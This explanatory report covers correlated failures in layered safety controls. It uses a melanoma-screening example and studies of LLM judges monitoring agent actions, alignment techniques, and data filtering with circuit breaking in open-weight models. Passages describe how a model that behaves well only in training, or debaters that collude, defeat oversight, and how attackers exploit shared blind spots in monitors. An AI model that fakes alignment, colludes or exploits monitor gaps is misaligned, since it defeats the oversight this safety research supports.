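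In their engineering lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call the dependence positive when one failure makes the other more likely. The product rule then underestimates the chance that both layers fail. It overestimates that chance when the dependence is negative, meaning that each layer tends to work when the other fails.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two pairs of layers that check what an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) is about to do, such as deleting a database. The product rule was accurate for one pair, but its predicted miss rate was far too low for the other. On 560 dangerous actions, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. The product rule predicts that they would both miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other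 also missed it 49% of the time. The other pair combined one judge with a set of 174 text patterns, which missed 13.4% on its own. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

A company that knows nothing about the dependence can still put limits on the answer:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The upper limit holds because two layers cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. The lower limit matters only when the layers are so poor that their failure rates add up to more than 100%. If A fails on 70% of cases and B on 60%, the rates add up to 130%, so both must fail on at least 30% of cases. For the skin-photo tool, 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 is negative, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.2, which means between 0 and 3 missed melanomas a year.

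The company should plan for 3, because the separate test results alone don't show that retraining prevents any misses that the guardrail doesn't.

### The four configurations

The company then checks each of the 15 cases and finds that the guardrail catches 12 of the melanomas, including all 9 that the retrained model now detects. The retrained model still misses the other 3 of those 12, and both layers miss the remaining 3 melanomas.

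| Configuration | Missed per year if dermatologists recognise every melanoma the guardrail sends them | Missed per year if they recognise 88.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 15 |
| Retraining alone | 6 | 6 |
| Guardrail alone | 3 | 4.4 |
| Both | 3 | 3.3 |

In the middle column, adding retraining to the guardrail achieves nothing. The guardrail fails on 3 of the 6 melanomas that retraining leaves, a rate of 50% rather than 20%, so the general rule gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 15 = 3, the worst result the limits allow.

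An overlap like this is fairly likely because the guardrail flags photographs that look unlike the training data, and the company bought new photographs to fill gaps in that same data. Some makers also create this overlap by retraining the model on inputs that its monitor flagged, which *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends as a way to improve the system over time. Retraining improves the model, but mostly on cases that the monitor was already catching.

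Commercial products show a similar pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tracked competing systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and sentiment in text from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement came on cases that all its competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. In one comparison, Amazon's sentiment system made 303 improvements, and at least one competitor already had the right answer in every case.

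Retraining may also change how well the guardrail works, and the table does not include this effect. The guardrail's score depends on how uncertain the model is. If retraining makes the model more confident about dark skin in general, including the melanomas it still misses, the guardrail might catch only 2 of the 6 and leave 4. The two layers together would then do worse than the guardrail alone. The upper limit of 3 does not rule this out, because it applies only if each layer fails as often in combination as it did alone. The company therefore has to test the layers together as well as separately.

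### What retraining still buys

If the guardrail fails, retraining cuts the misses from 15 a year to 6. A manager who looked only at the middle column would not see this benefit and might cancel the retraining to save money. If a software fault switched the guardrail off unnoticed for two months, the original model would miss about 5 melanomas that year, right at the company's limit, and the retrained one about 3.5.

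Retraining also makes the company less dependent on the dermatologists who review the flagged photographs. With the guardrail alone, they have to recognise 83% of the flagged melanomas to keep the tool within its limit of 5 misses. With both layers, if they recognise a share *s* of the flagged melanomas, 6 − 3*s* misses remain, so recognising a third is enough. This counts a melanoma as found if the tool itself returns "refer". The right-hand column of the table assumes that the dermatologists recognise 88.5%, the rate from the hospital study of DERM.

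Yang ran into the same issue with the judges, which could refer a case to a person instead of blocking it. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice.

### Choosing the next layer by what remains

The 3 remaining melanomas are in blurred photographs, which explains why both layers failed. Retraining cannot recover the lost detail, and a blurred melanoma can look like a smooth, ordinary mole, so the model misclassifies it with high confidence and the guardrail does not trigger.

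The company adds the blur check, which prompts the doctor to take a new picture while the patient is still in the room. The tool recognises 2 of the 3 melanomas in the new pictures, which leaves 1 miss a year.

Lowering the guardrail's threshold might also have caught 2 more melanomas, but with the original model it required 1,600 extra reviews a year. More training photographs of dark skin would probably have caught none. The retake check works with little extra work because it addresses blurred pictures, the cause of the remaining misses. On its own, it would look like the weakest of the three controls because it helps only with those pictures, so a company that ranked controls by their separate results would have tried it last.

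Yang's results show that such a ranking can be misleading. Adding a pack of cloud-computing rules to the text patterns reduced the number of missed dangerous actions by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing new when added to a system that already had three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, but it caught a few that three judges had missed.

Before choosing another control, the company should therefore list the remaining misses, note the cause of each, and look for a control that acts on the most common cause. If the one remaining miss was a sharp photograph of a rare type of melanoma, the next step is another dataset fix.

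### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers have studied this problem for decades in equipment such as pressure sensors and safety valves. Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause of a common-cause failure into a *root cause*, the basic reason for the failure, and a *coupling factor*, the property that exposes several components to that root cause. In the skin-photo tool, the root cause is a shaking hand and the coupling factor is that the model and the guardrail both use the same photograph. The company can act on either by getting sharper pictures or by giving the guardrail another source of information.

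The most widely used way to put a number on shared failures is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failures of a component into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and the rest are independent. If two similar layers each fail with probability *p*, then approximately:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × *p*)² + β × *p*

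Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, meaning both layers fail at once, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% and the independent part is 0.009² = 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, so both layers fail together about eleven times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

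| Layers | Fail together if independent | Fail together if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two, each failing 0.5% of the time | 0.0025% | 0.052% |
| Three, each failing 1% of the time | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The shared part makes up most of each figure in the right-hand column. Adding a third layer of the same kind barely changes the result, because the shared causes disable it too. Halving each layer's failure rate halves the result, whereas it would cut the result to a quarter if the two layers failed independently.

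β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, provides a checklist of 37 questions that gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. The estimate can be too high or too low. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in its own models may lead to overestimates of common-cause failure.

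For learned layers, a β from industrial equipment would probably be far too low. Putting the results for Yang's two judges into the formula gives a β of about 46%. A checklist from 1987 gives only 30% for equipment with the worst possible answer to every question.

The beta-factor model also fits poorly when the layers differ. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, but a blurred photograph has no effect on a rule that refers any patient whose mole has bled. It also uses a single β for all layers, but the 3 shared misses in the skin-photo example are all of the guardrail's failures and only half of the retrained model's. With so few cases, the company is better off counting the overlap directly. The beta factor is most useful earlier, as a check on very low combined failure rates obtained by multiplying the layers' individual rates.

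### Evidence that learned layers fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025) examines whether methods of making advanced AI systems safe share failures. It compares seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, by argument and without experiments.

Three of the easiest techniques to adopt share almost all their failure modes. They are training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three start from the same kind of pretrained model and depend on an answer being easier to judge than to produce. A model that behaved well only during training could defeat any of them.

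Two other techniques complement each other better. In *debate*, which is still unproven in practice, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. *Representation engineering* changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not threaten it, though early deception might. The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. That follows from the arithmetic, but the paper acknowledges that its judgements about each technique are tentative, and it gives no probabilities to put into a formula.

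*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same ordinary mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

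This measure considers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often that happens, which matters to anyone building layers. It is useless for a tool with only two possible answers, because two wrong answers to the same photograph are always identical.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to what a company needs. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

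similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1%, so they agree on 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of this measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

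Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference remained after they allowed for differences in accuracy. If a judge tends to make the same errors as the model it checks, it will pass those errors.

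Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. If the link with accuracy still holds, today's models share more mistakes than those did, but neither study can show that.

The most worrying evidence for the skin-photo company comes from Toups and colleagues, who reanalysed predictions on the Diverse Dermatology Images. The skin-disease models were more likely to all succeed or all fail together on darker skin than on lighter skin, so a second model would add least for patients with darker skin, who need it most. Dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, so two dermatologists are not independent layers either, though their overlap was about the same for every skin tone.

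Failures can coincide even if the models share no defect, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all melanomas are easy, so that neither of two layers ever misses them, and the other half are hard, so that each layer independently misses 20%. Each layer then misses 10% overall, and the product rule predicts that both miss 1%. In fact both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of the total. Yang tried to separate difficulty from other causes and found that it explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures between judges, depending on how it was measured. A company can use the joint failure rate without knowing why failures coincide, but it needs to know why to tell whether a different second model would help.

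### Making layers fail differently

A guardrail is most valuable where training has failed. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that monitoring ideally be "decorrelated" from the techniques used in training.

The company could train the guardrail on photographs from hospitals that contributed nothing to the main model. This helps if the main model's gaps are specific to its own sources. It doesn't help with melanomas that are rare in every hospital, or with labelling errors that dermatologists share because they learned from the same textbooks. A dataset fix can also weaken a later layer, as when filtering toxic text out of the training data leaves a model worse at recognising it.

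A second picture taken with a different sensor, a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier that doctors hold against the skin), would not share the phone camera's blur, but the same doctor would take both pictures. If the doctor examines the wrong mole, both pictures show the wrong mole. Rausand and Lundteigen list the same staff, procedures and location among the coupling factors that engineers should look for, and all three apply in a small surgery.

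Using different model families is the easiest way to get diversity, but the evidence that it helps is weak. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Goel and colleagues suggest that even a different architecture may not be enough.

Yang expresses the value of such combinations as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint failure rate:

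*n* = ln P(all fail) / ln *g*

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate failure rates. Two independent layers score 2, and two equally good layers that always fail together score 1. Pairs of judges from one company scored 1.22 to 1.32. Pairs that included a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 1.26 to 1.34, which is hardly better. The text patterns combined with a judge scored 1.86 to 2.09. (These scores count a case passed to a person as a miss.)

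Those last scores suggest that hand-written rules are probably the best partner for a learned model within the areas the rules cover. On a set of actions from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud computing, they missed 53%. A layer like that could be fully independent of its partner and still let through half of what the partner misses. The scores also somewhat overstate the rules' performance, because their developers had tuned or patched them on the other two sets of test cases. Yang concludes that the tests detected no link, but that independence "was not established".

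Guardrails that seem different may also respond to the same inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a test of monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. Two monitors together reduced the *residual hazard*, the danger that remains with the monitors running, from 0.202 to 0.127. A further monitor added almost nothing on corrupted images, because the monitor for unfamiliar images already rejected them. The improvement also had an availability cost of 0.275, partly because the monitors rejected images that the system would have handled correctly.

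Each additional kind of layer also adds maintenance work. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because its complexity leads to maintenance mistakes. If a small company has three different checks but only one engineer who understands them, its reliance on that engineer is a new coupling factor between the checks.

### When no number is defensible

All these formulas treat a system's failure rate as steady. That is reasonable for detecting melanomas, because moles don't change in response to guardrails, but not for blocking people who want a chatbot's help with a weapon, because they keep changing their requests until one works.

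Suppose 0.01% of harmful requests get past both layers. Someone who sends 10,000 random variations then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker would do better, since each refusal reveals something about what the layers detect. Yang's tests included no such attacker, and he warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from someone who targets the cases both layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a safeguard's strength and its overlap with other safeguards both change with the attacker.

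The upper limit min(*a*, *b*) does not help here, because the attacker can raise both *a* and *b*. The makers can still report what happened when skilled people attacked the whole system, how long those people had and what they knew about it. They should not use those results to estimate a probability of failure against attackers in general.

Even without an attacker, an estimate may rest on too few cases. In one of Yang's three sets of cases, the rules and a judge never missed the same action in 129 attempts. The product rule would give a rate well under 1%, but zero failures in 129 attempts are also consistent with a true rate of 2%. The skin-photo company has even less data. Its 3 misses among 50 melanomas are consistent with a long-run average of 1 to 8 a year, a range that extends above its limit of 5.

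## Testing the layers separately and together

A range of 1 to 8 missed melanomas a year is too wide for deciding whether the skin-photo tool can return. The company needs to test on more melanomas, using photographs that played no part in training the model, setting the threshold or choosing the layers. It added the blur check after studying the misses among its first 50 melanomas, so the single miss that remained among them probably understates the tool's miss rate.

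### Every combination on the same photographs

The company has three controls: retraining, the guardrail for doubtful photographs and the blur check. Each can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The company has tried the four without the blur check and the one with all three controls on. It should run all eight on the same new photographs and record what each layer did with each photograph. The company could not have learned from totals alone that the guardrail's 3 misses were also among the retrained model's 6.

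Using the same photographs also makes the comparison more precise. Retraining corrected 9 of the old model's 15 misses and added none. If the two models were equally good, each changed answer would have been as likely to be a new mistake as a correction, and all 9 would be corrections only once in 512 times (2⁹). If the company had tested each model on a different set of 50 melanomas, chance would have produced a gap as wide as 15 misses to 6 about one time in 40.

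Each extra layer doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten layers would take 1,024 runs. A company with ten layers can instead test the system with every layer off, with every layer on, with each layer alone, and with each layer missing, which takes 22 runs. Leaving one layer out shows what it adds to the finished system, and running it alone shows how much protection is left if all the others fail.

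Stored photographs can't fully test the blur check, because an archive usually doesn't have the second picture needed when the check rejects the first. The company can ask clinics to photograph each lesion twice and use the second photograph only after a rejection. The guardrail also depends on a dermatologist recognising the melanomas it flags, so dermatologists have to review the flagged photographs, with no more time per case than they will have in practice.

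### Retesting the guardrail after retraining

Retraining changes the guardrail's scores, which depend on the model and its training data. A threshold that flagged 800 photographs with the old model might flag 300 if the new model is more confident, or 1,500 if it is less confident. The company therefore has to measure the guardrail's sensitivity and workload again after each retraining, even if the guardrail's code hasn't changed.

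If the retest leads the company to move the threshold, it needs other photographs for the final test.

### Test data with the same gaps

The three melanomas that both the retrained model and the guardrail missed were in blurred photographs. If the company bought its new test photographs from hospitals with good cameras and trained photographers, the set would contain few or no blurred pictures, and the two layers together might appear to miss nothing. When test data lack the same kinds of cases as the training data, those cases are often the ones on which several layers fail together.

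Wrong test labels can also hide failures. If the dermatologists who labelled the training data also label the test data, the test will treat "do not refer" as the correct answer for any melanoma they mistake for a harmless mole. Biopsy results prevent this only for lesions that someone thought worth a biopsy, so the company should also follow some of the patients with supposedly harmless moles for long enough to detect missed melanomas.

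Before collecting anything, the company can list the conditions the test has to cover, such as the darkest skin tones, the soles of the feet, cheap phones and poor light. It should then count how many melanomas it has for each. If it has none for a condition, the test doesn't measure performance under that condition, however good the overall result.

### How many melanomas the test needs

The company's limit of 5 misses in 50 is a miss rate of 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the system's miss rate is below 10%, the company needs a test that a system missing exactly 10% would pass at most 5% of the time. Such a system detects all of *n* melanomas with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 melanomas and 4.7% for 29, so testing the system on 29 melanomas is enough if it detects them all.

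If the company wants to allow one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none. For 46 melanomas, the sum is 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 4.8%. The same method gives 61 melanomas if the company allows two misses.

| Melanomas in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the system truly misses 2% | Chance of passing if it truly misses 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
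| 29 | 0 | 56% | 17% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% | 28% |

Both of these systems meet the limit. The 2% rate corresponds to the company's result with all three controls, and the 6% rate to its result without the blur check. The 29-melanoma test is the smallest, but it would reject the 2% system nearly half the time. The 61-melanoma test usually passes that system but still rejects the 6% one 72% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a system breaks the limit, and the company shouldn't report it that way. The 6% system would need a test with roughly 300 melanomas, or six years' worth, to have an 80% chance of passing.

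The company has to choose the size of the test before it starts. If it tests the system on 29 melanomas, extends the test to 46 after one miss, and extends it again to 61 after a second, a system that misses 10% of melanomas gets three opportunities to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%.

Sixty-one melanomas are more than the tool's dark-skinned patients have in a year, and the company receives none of their photographs while the tool is withdrawn. The company also can't train on any melanoma it uses in the test. The shortage of photographs that caused the hazard therefore also makes it harder to show that the hazard is controlled. Ten pictures of one mole don't help, because the layers will probably treat them alike.

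A pass is also weak evidence about smaller groups. If 10 of the 61 melanomas were on the soles of the feet and the system caught them all, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 26%.

### The whole system in realistic use

The last test runs the complete system with family doctors, using their own phones in appointments of the usual length, because doctors may ignore the request for a new photograph when the waiting room is full, or a flagged case may sit in a queue for weeks. The test counts every undetected melanoma, as the company's limit does.

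Such a trial would need about 12,200 patients with dark skin to include 61 melanomas, which is probably beyond a small company. A smaller trial can still measure how people behave, because that doesn't require any melanomas. If doctors ignore a third of the requests for a new photograph, the company will notice within a hundred requests. It can then correct the results it got from stored photographs. Retakes would prevent 1.3 missed melanomas a year instead of 2, and the expected number still missed would rise from 1 to about 1.7.

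During the trial, the tool should be able to add a referral but not cancel one, so that no patient loses a referral by taking part.

### A published test of a filter and a second layer

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a dataset fix and a second layer in every combination against a different hazard, a language model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They used *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter, so both layers had to be built into the model itself.

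The dataset fix was a two-stage filter. The first stage selected every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The second used a trained classifier to determine which of those documents to remove. On labelled examples, the first stage caught 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of the documents it selected were harmless, which is why the filter had a second stage. The full filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

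O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The *strong* filter removed every document flagged using only the list, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The *weak* filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless and removed 4.96%. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data, and another on unfiltered data for comparison.

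Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to make a weapon, so O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy, WMDP-Bio, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They removed the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

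| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat facts, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat facts, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either version of the biothreat questions. The strong filter reduced the model's score to that level when the model rated each answer separately, but left it about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. The weak filter seems like the better choice because it protected about as well and did not measurably reduce general ability.

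The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power.

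### What circuit breaking added

The second layer was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to lose its ability to handle an unwanted topic. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called vectors, which it passes from one stage of processing to the next. Circuit breaking trains the model to produce vectors for text about the unwanted topic that are at right angles to the original ones, so that later stages can't use them, while keeping the vectors for harmless text the same.

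O'Brien and colleagues combined three filter settings (none, weak and strong) with three options for the second layer (none, circuit breaking, and circuit breaking with extra training against disturbances inside the model). They tested all nine combinations on the same questions.

The two layers had different weaknesses. In one test, the researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt included the passage, because a model that had never learned a fact could read it there. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the passage.

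Circuit breaking, however, wore off quickly when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the effect of filtering lasted. This is good evidence for retesting a layer after retraining, because nobody was attacking the model and the articles had nothing to do with biology. Retraining is less likely to affect a guardrail outside the model, since it doesn't change the guardrail's parameters. But the skin-photo guardrail's score comes partly from the model, so retraining can still affect it.

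Models with both layers resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone, and did about as well on the other tests. But no tested combination of layers withstood every combined attack. A developer who tested the attacks only one at a time would have overestimated how well the layers worked.

A control that seems certain to help can do harm, and only testing it in combination with the others will reveal this. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether adding false information to the training data would help more than just filtering out true information. They had another language model rewrite relevant papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed these into the final phase of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests the false papers raised the model's score on the biothreat questions. The researchers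 suspect that the papers familiarised the model with the vocabulary, which helped it guess.

### Replications and criticism

Other teams have found the same basic effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved its useful abilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly adjusted it to become worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

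O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They found that models another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text were only slightly more resistant to further training, and less resistant to some prompt attacks. This fits the earlier finding that filtering out toxic text can make later corrections less effective.

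The most direct challenge to the 10,000-step result comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026). In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models in short runs, three per setting, and found that the measured advantage of filtering depended on how the models' weights were represented. Three short runs per setting are not much evidence, but they are enough reason to treat the 10,000 steps as the result of one test procedure, not as a guarantee.

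Some of the early claims were too strong. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the filtered model's multiple-choice scores were above chance from the start and rose with further training. O'Brien (2026), the first author, has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that he worries the paper painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he argued that a model adds little by reading dangerous facts from a search result, because a person could read them too. He now considers this a mistake, since AI agents greatly speed up his own programming even though he already knows how to program.

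### What the test leaves unproved

Making a weapon takes planning and laboratory skill, which questions about biology do not measure. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, and a high score would not prove that it is dangerous. The questions also came from the same collection of papers as the filter's list of terms, which raises the problem of shared gaps again. A document that taught the same facts in other words could pass the filter, and the test might not detect what the model had learned from it.

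The models were weak as well as small. They had not been trained as chatbots, and the unfiltered one scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. A more capable model might work out missing facts from what it knows about the rest of biology. Some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, which Anthropic calls an open problem. However, Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, both found that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as their models grew, though none of those models had more than 3 billion parameters.

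One recent result, on hacking instead of biology, comes from a much larger model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Even if they are accurate, the filtered model is better at hacking than the model it replaces, so the filter only slowed the growth of the hazard.

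Filtering did not eliminate the hazard in *Deep Ignorance* either. A model can get the facts it needs to help with a weapon from its original training, a user's prompt or further training. Filtering removed much of what the model would have learned in its original training and made it slower to teach the model those facts later, but did nothing about facts in the prompt. Developers still need other layers to address prompts and further training.

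Those layers are easier to add when a company keeps the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use facts it is given could even be an advantage in that case. The company could give vetted researchers a version connected to a database of sensitive biology and give everyone else the model without it.

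## Recording and disclosing the residual risk

The skin-photo company runs the 46-melanoma test, which allows one miss, and the tool with all three controls misses one. At that rate, about 1 of the 50 melanomas a year would go undetected, and the company can be 95% confident that the long-run average is below 5 a year, which only just meets its limit. The company now has to record the remaining risk, because the people who approve, inspect, use and later change the tool will mostly be different.

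### The records and their readers

A *hazard log* is a running list of hazards and the work still to do on each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, describes it as a management tool that can feed into a tracking system that assigns actions for every hazard whose risk is still unacceptable. The *risk management file* is the full set of documents that risk management produces, including the plan, the analyses and the decisions. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard also puts the test plan in the file.

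A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A *system card* is a report that an AI developer publishes about a new model.

| Record | Main readers | What they need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Engineers and managers | Which hazards still need work, and who is doing it |
| Risk management file | The maker and outside assessors | A trail from each hazard to its controls and their test results |
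| Safety case | Whoever approves the release | Reasons to believe that the evidence supports the claim of safety |
| Instructions for use | Doctors and clinics | How to use the tool, and when not to rely on it |
| System card | Customers, researchers and the public | What the developer tested, found and decided |

The figures in these documents can easily become inconsistent. For example, an engineer might retrain the model and update the log, while the instructions still list last year's miss rate and the sales brochure lists an even older one. The company can prevent this by keeping one master entry for each hazard, marked with the versions of the model and the test data, and copying every published figure from it.

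### What the rules require

ISO 14971 requires the risk management file to trace each hazard from the risk analysis, through the controls, to the evaluation of the residual risk. The manufacturer must confirm that each control is in the product and that it works, so recording only that a blur check is installed is not enough. The manufacturer must also look for new risks created by the controls and tell users about significant residual risks.

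The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to prepare *technical documentation* before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the documentation must contain what authorities and outside assessors need to judge whether the system complies. A medical device maker prepares a single set of documents for both the AI Act and device law. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create and assessors must accept. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, covers how to prepare and keep these documents.

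The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Several items bear directly on residual risk:

- the main design choices and the reasons for them, including any trade-offs in meeting the Act's requirements
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
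- a detailed description of the risk management system under Article 9
- relevant changes over the system's life

Annex IV never uses the words "residual risk" but covers the subject by reference to Article 9, which requires the maker to judge that risk acceptable. A maker could therefore fill in every heading without putting the number of missed melanomas where an assessor would quickly find it.

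Users don't receive the technical documentation, so they rely on the instructions for use, which the European Commission's *Article 13* covers. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could reduce that accuracy or create a risk. They must also describe the human oversight measures and any maintenance the system needs. Makers must report performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which it clearly is for a tool with a history of missing melanomas on dark skin.

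These duties are due to start in August 2028 for medical devices, but they may never take effect. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes a Commission proposal to revise the medical device regulations so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to such devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* nevertheless tells manufacturers that "dual compliance is here to stay" and advises them to use the extra time to prepare. Most of this information belongs in an ISO 14971 file anyway, so a company that records it now will waste little work if the law changes.

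The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and under revision. Item 1.4 of *Manage*, part of the framework's playbook, covers residual risk. In it, NIST asks organisations to document the risks that remain for those who acquire an AI system and for its end users. NIST suggests marking each risk as accepted, transferred or subject to minimal mitigation, and telling acquirers about the system's known limitations and the requirements for using it safely.

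Item 1.4 defines negative residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this would exclude the one melanoma that still goes undetected each year, because the company has mitigated the risk of missed melanomas. The ISO definition, the risk that remains after the controls, is safer to use. The word "transferred" can also mislead, because insurance can move the cost of a lawsuit from the company to an insurer but does not reduce the harm to the patient.

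### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, the machine-learning guide that ISO published in June, builds on BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). The 2023 guide warned that makers may overlook hazards or underestimate risks because they have little experience with similar devices. It also mentions an image-recognition system that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow behind the wolves. A maker who finds a shortcut like this should record it as a cause, because more photographs with the same backgrounds would not remove it.

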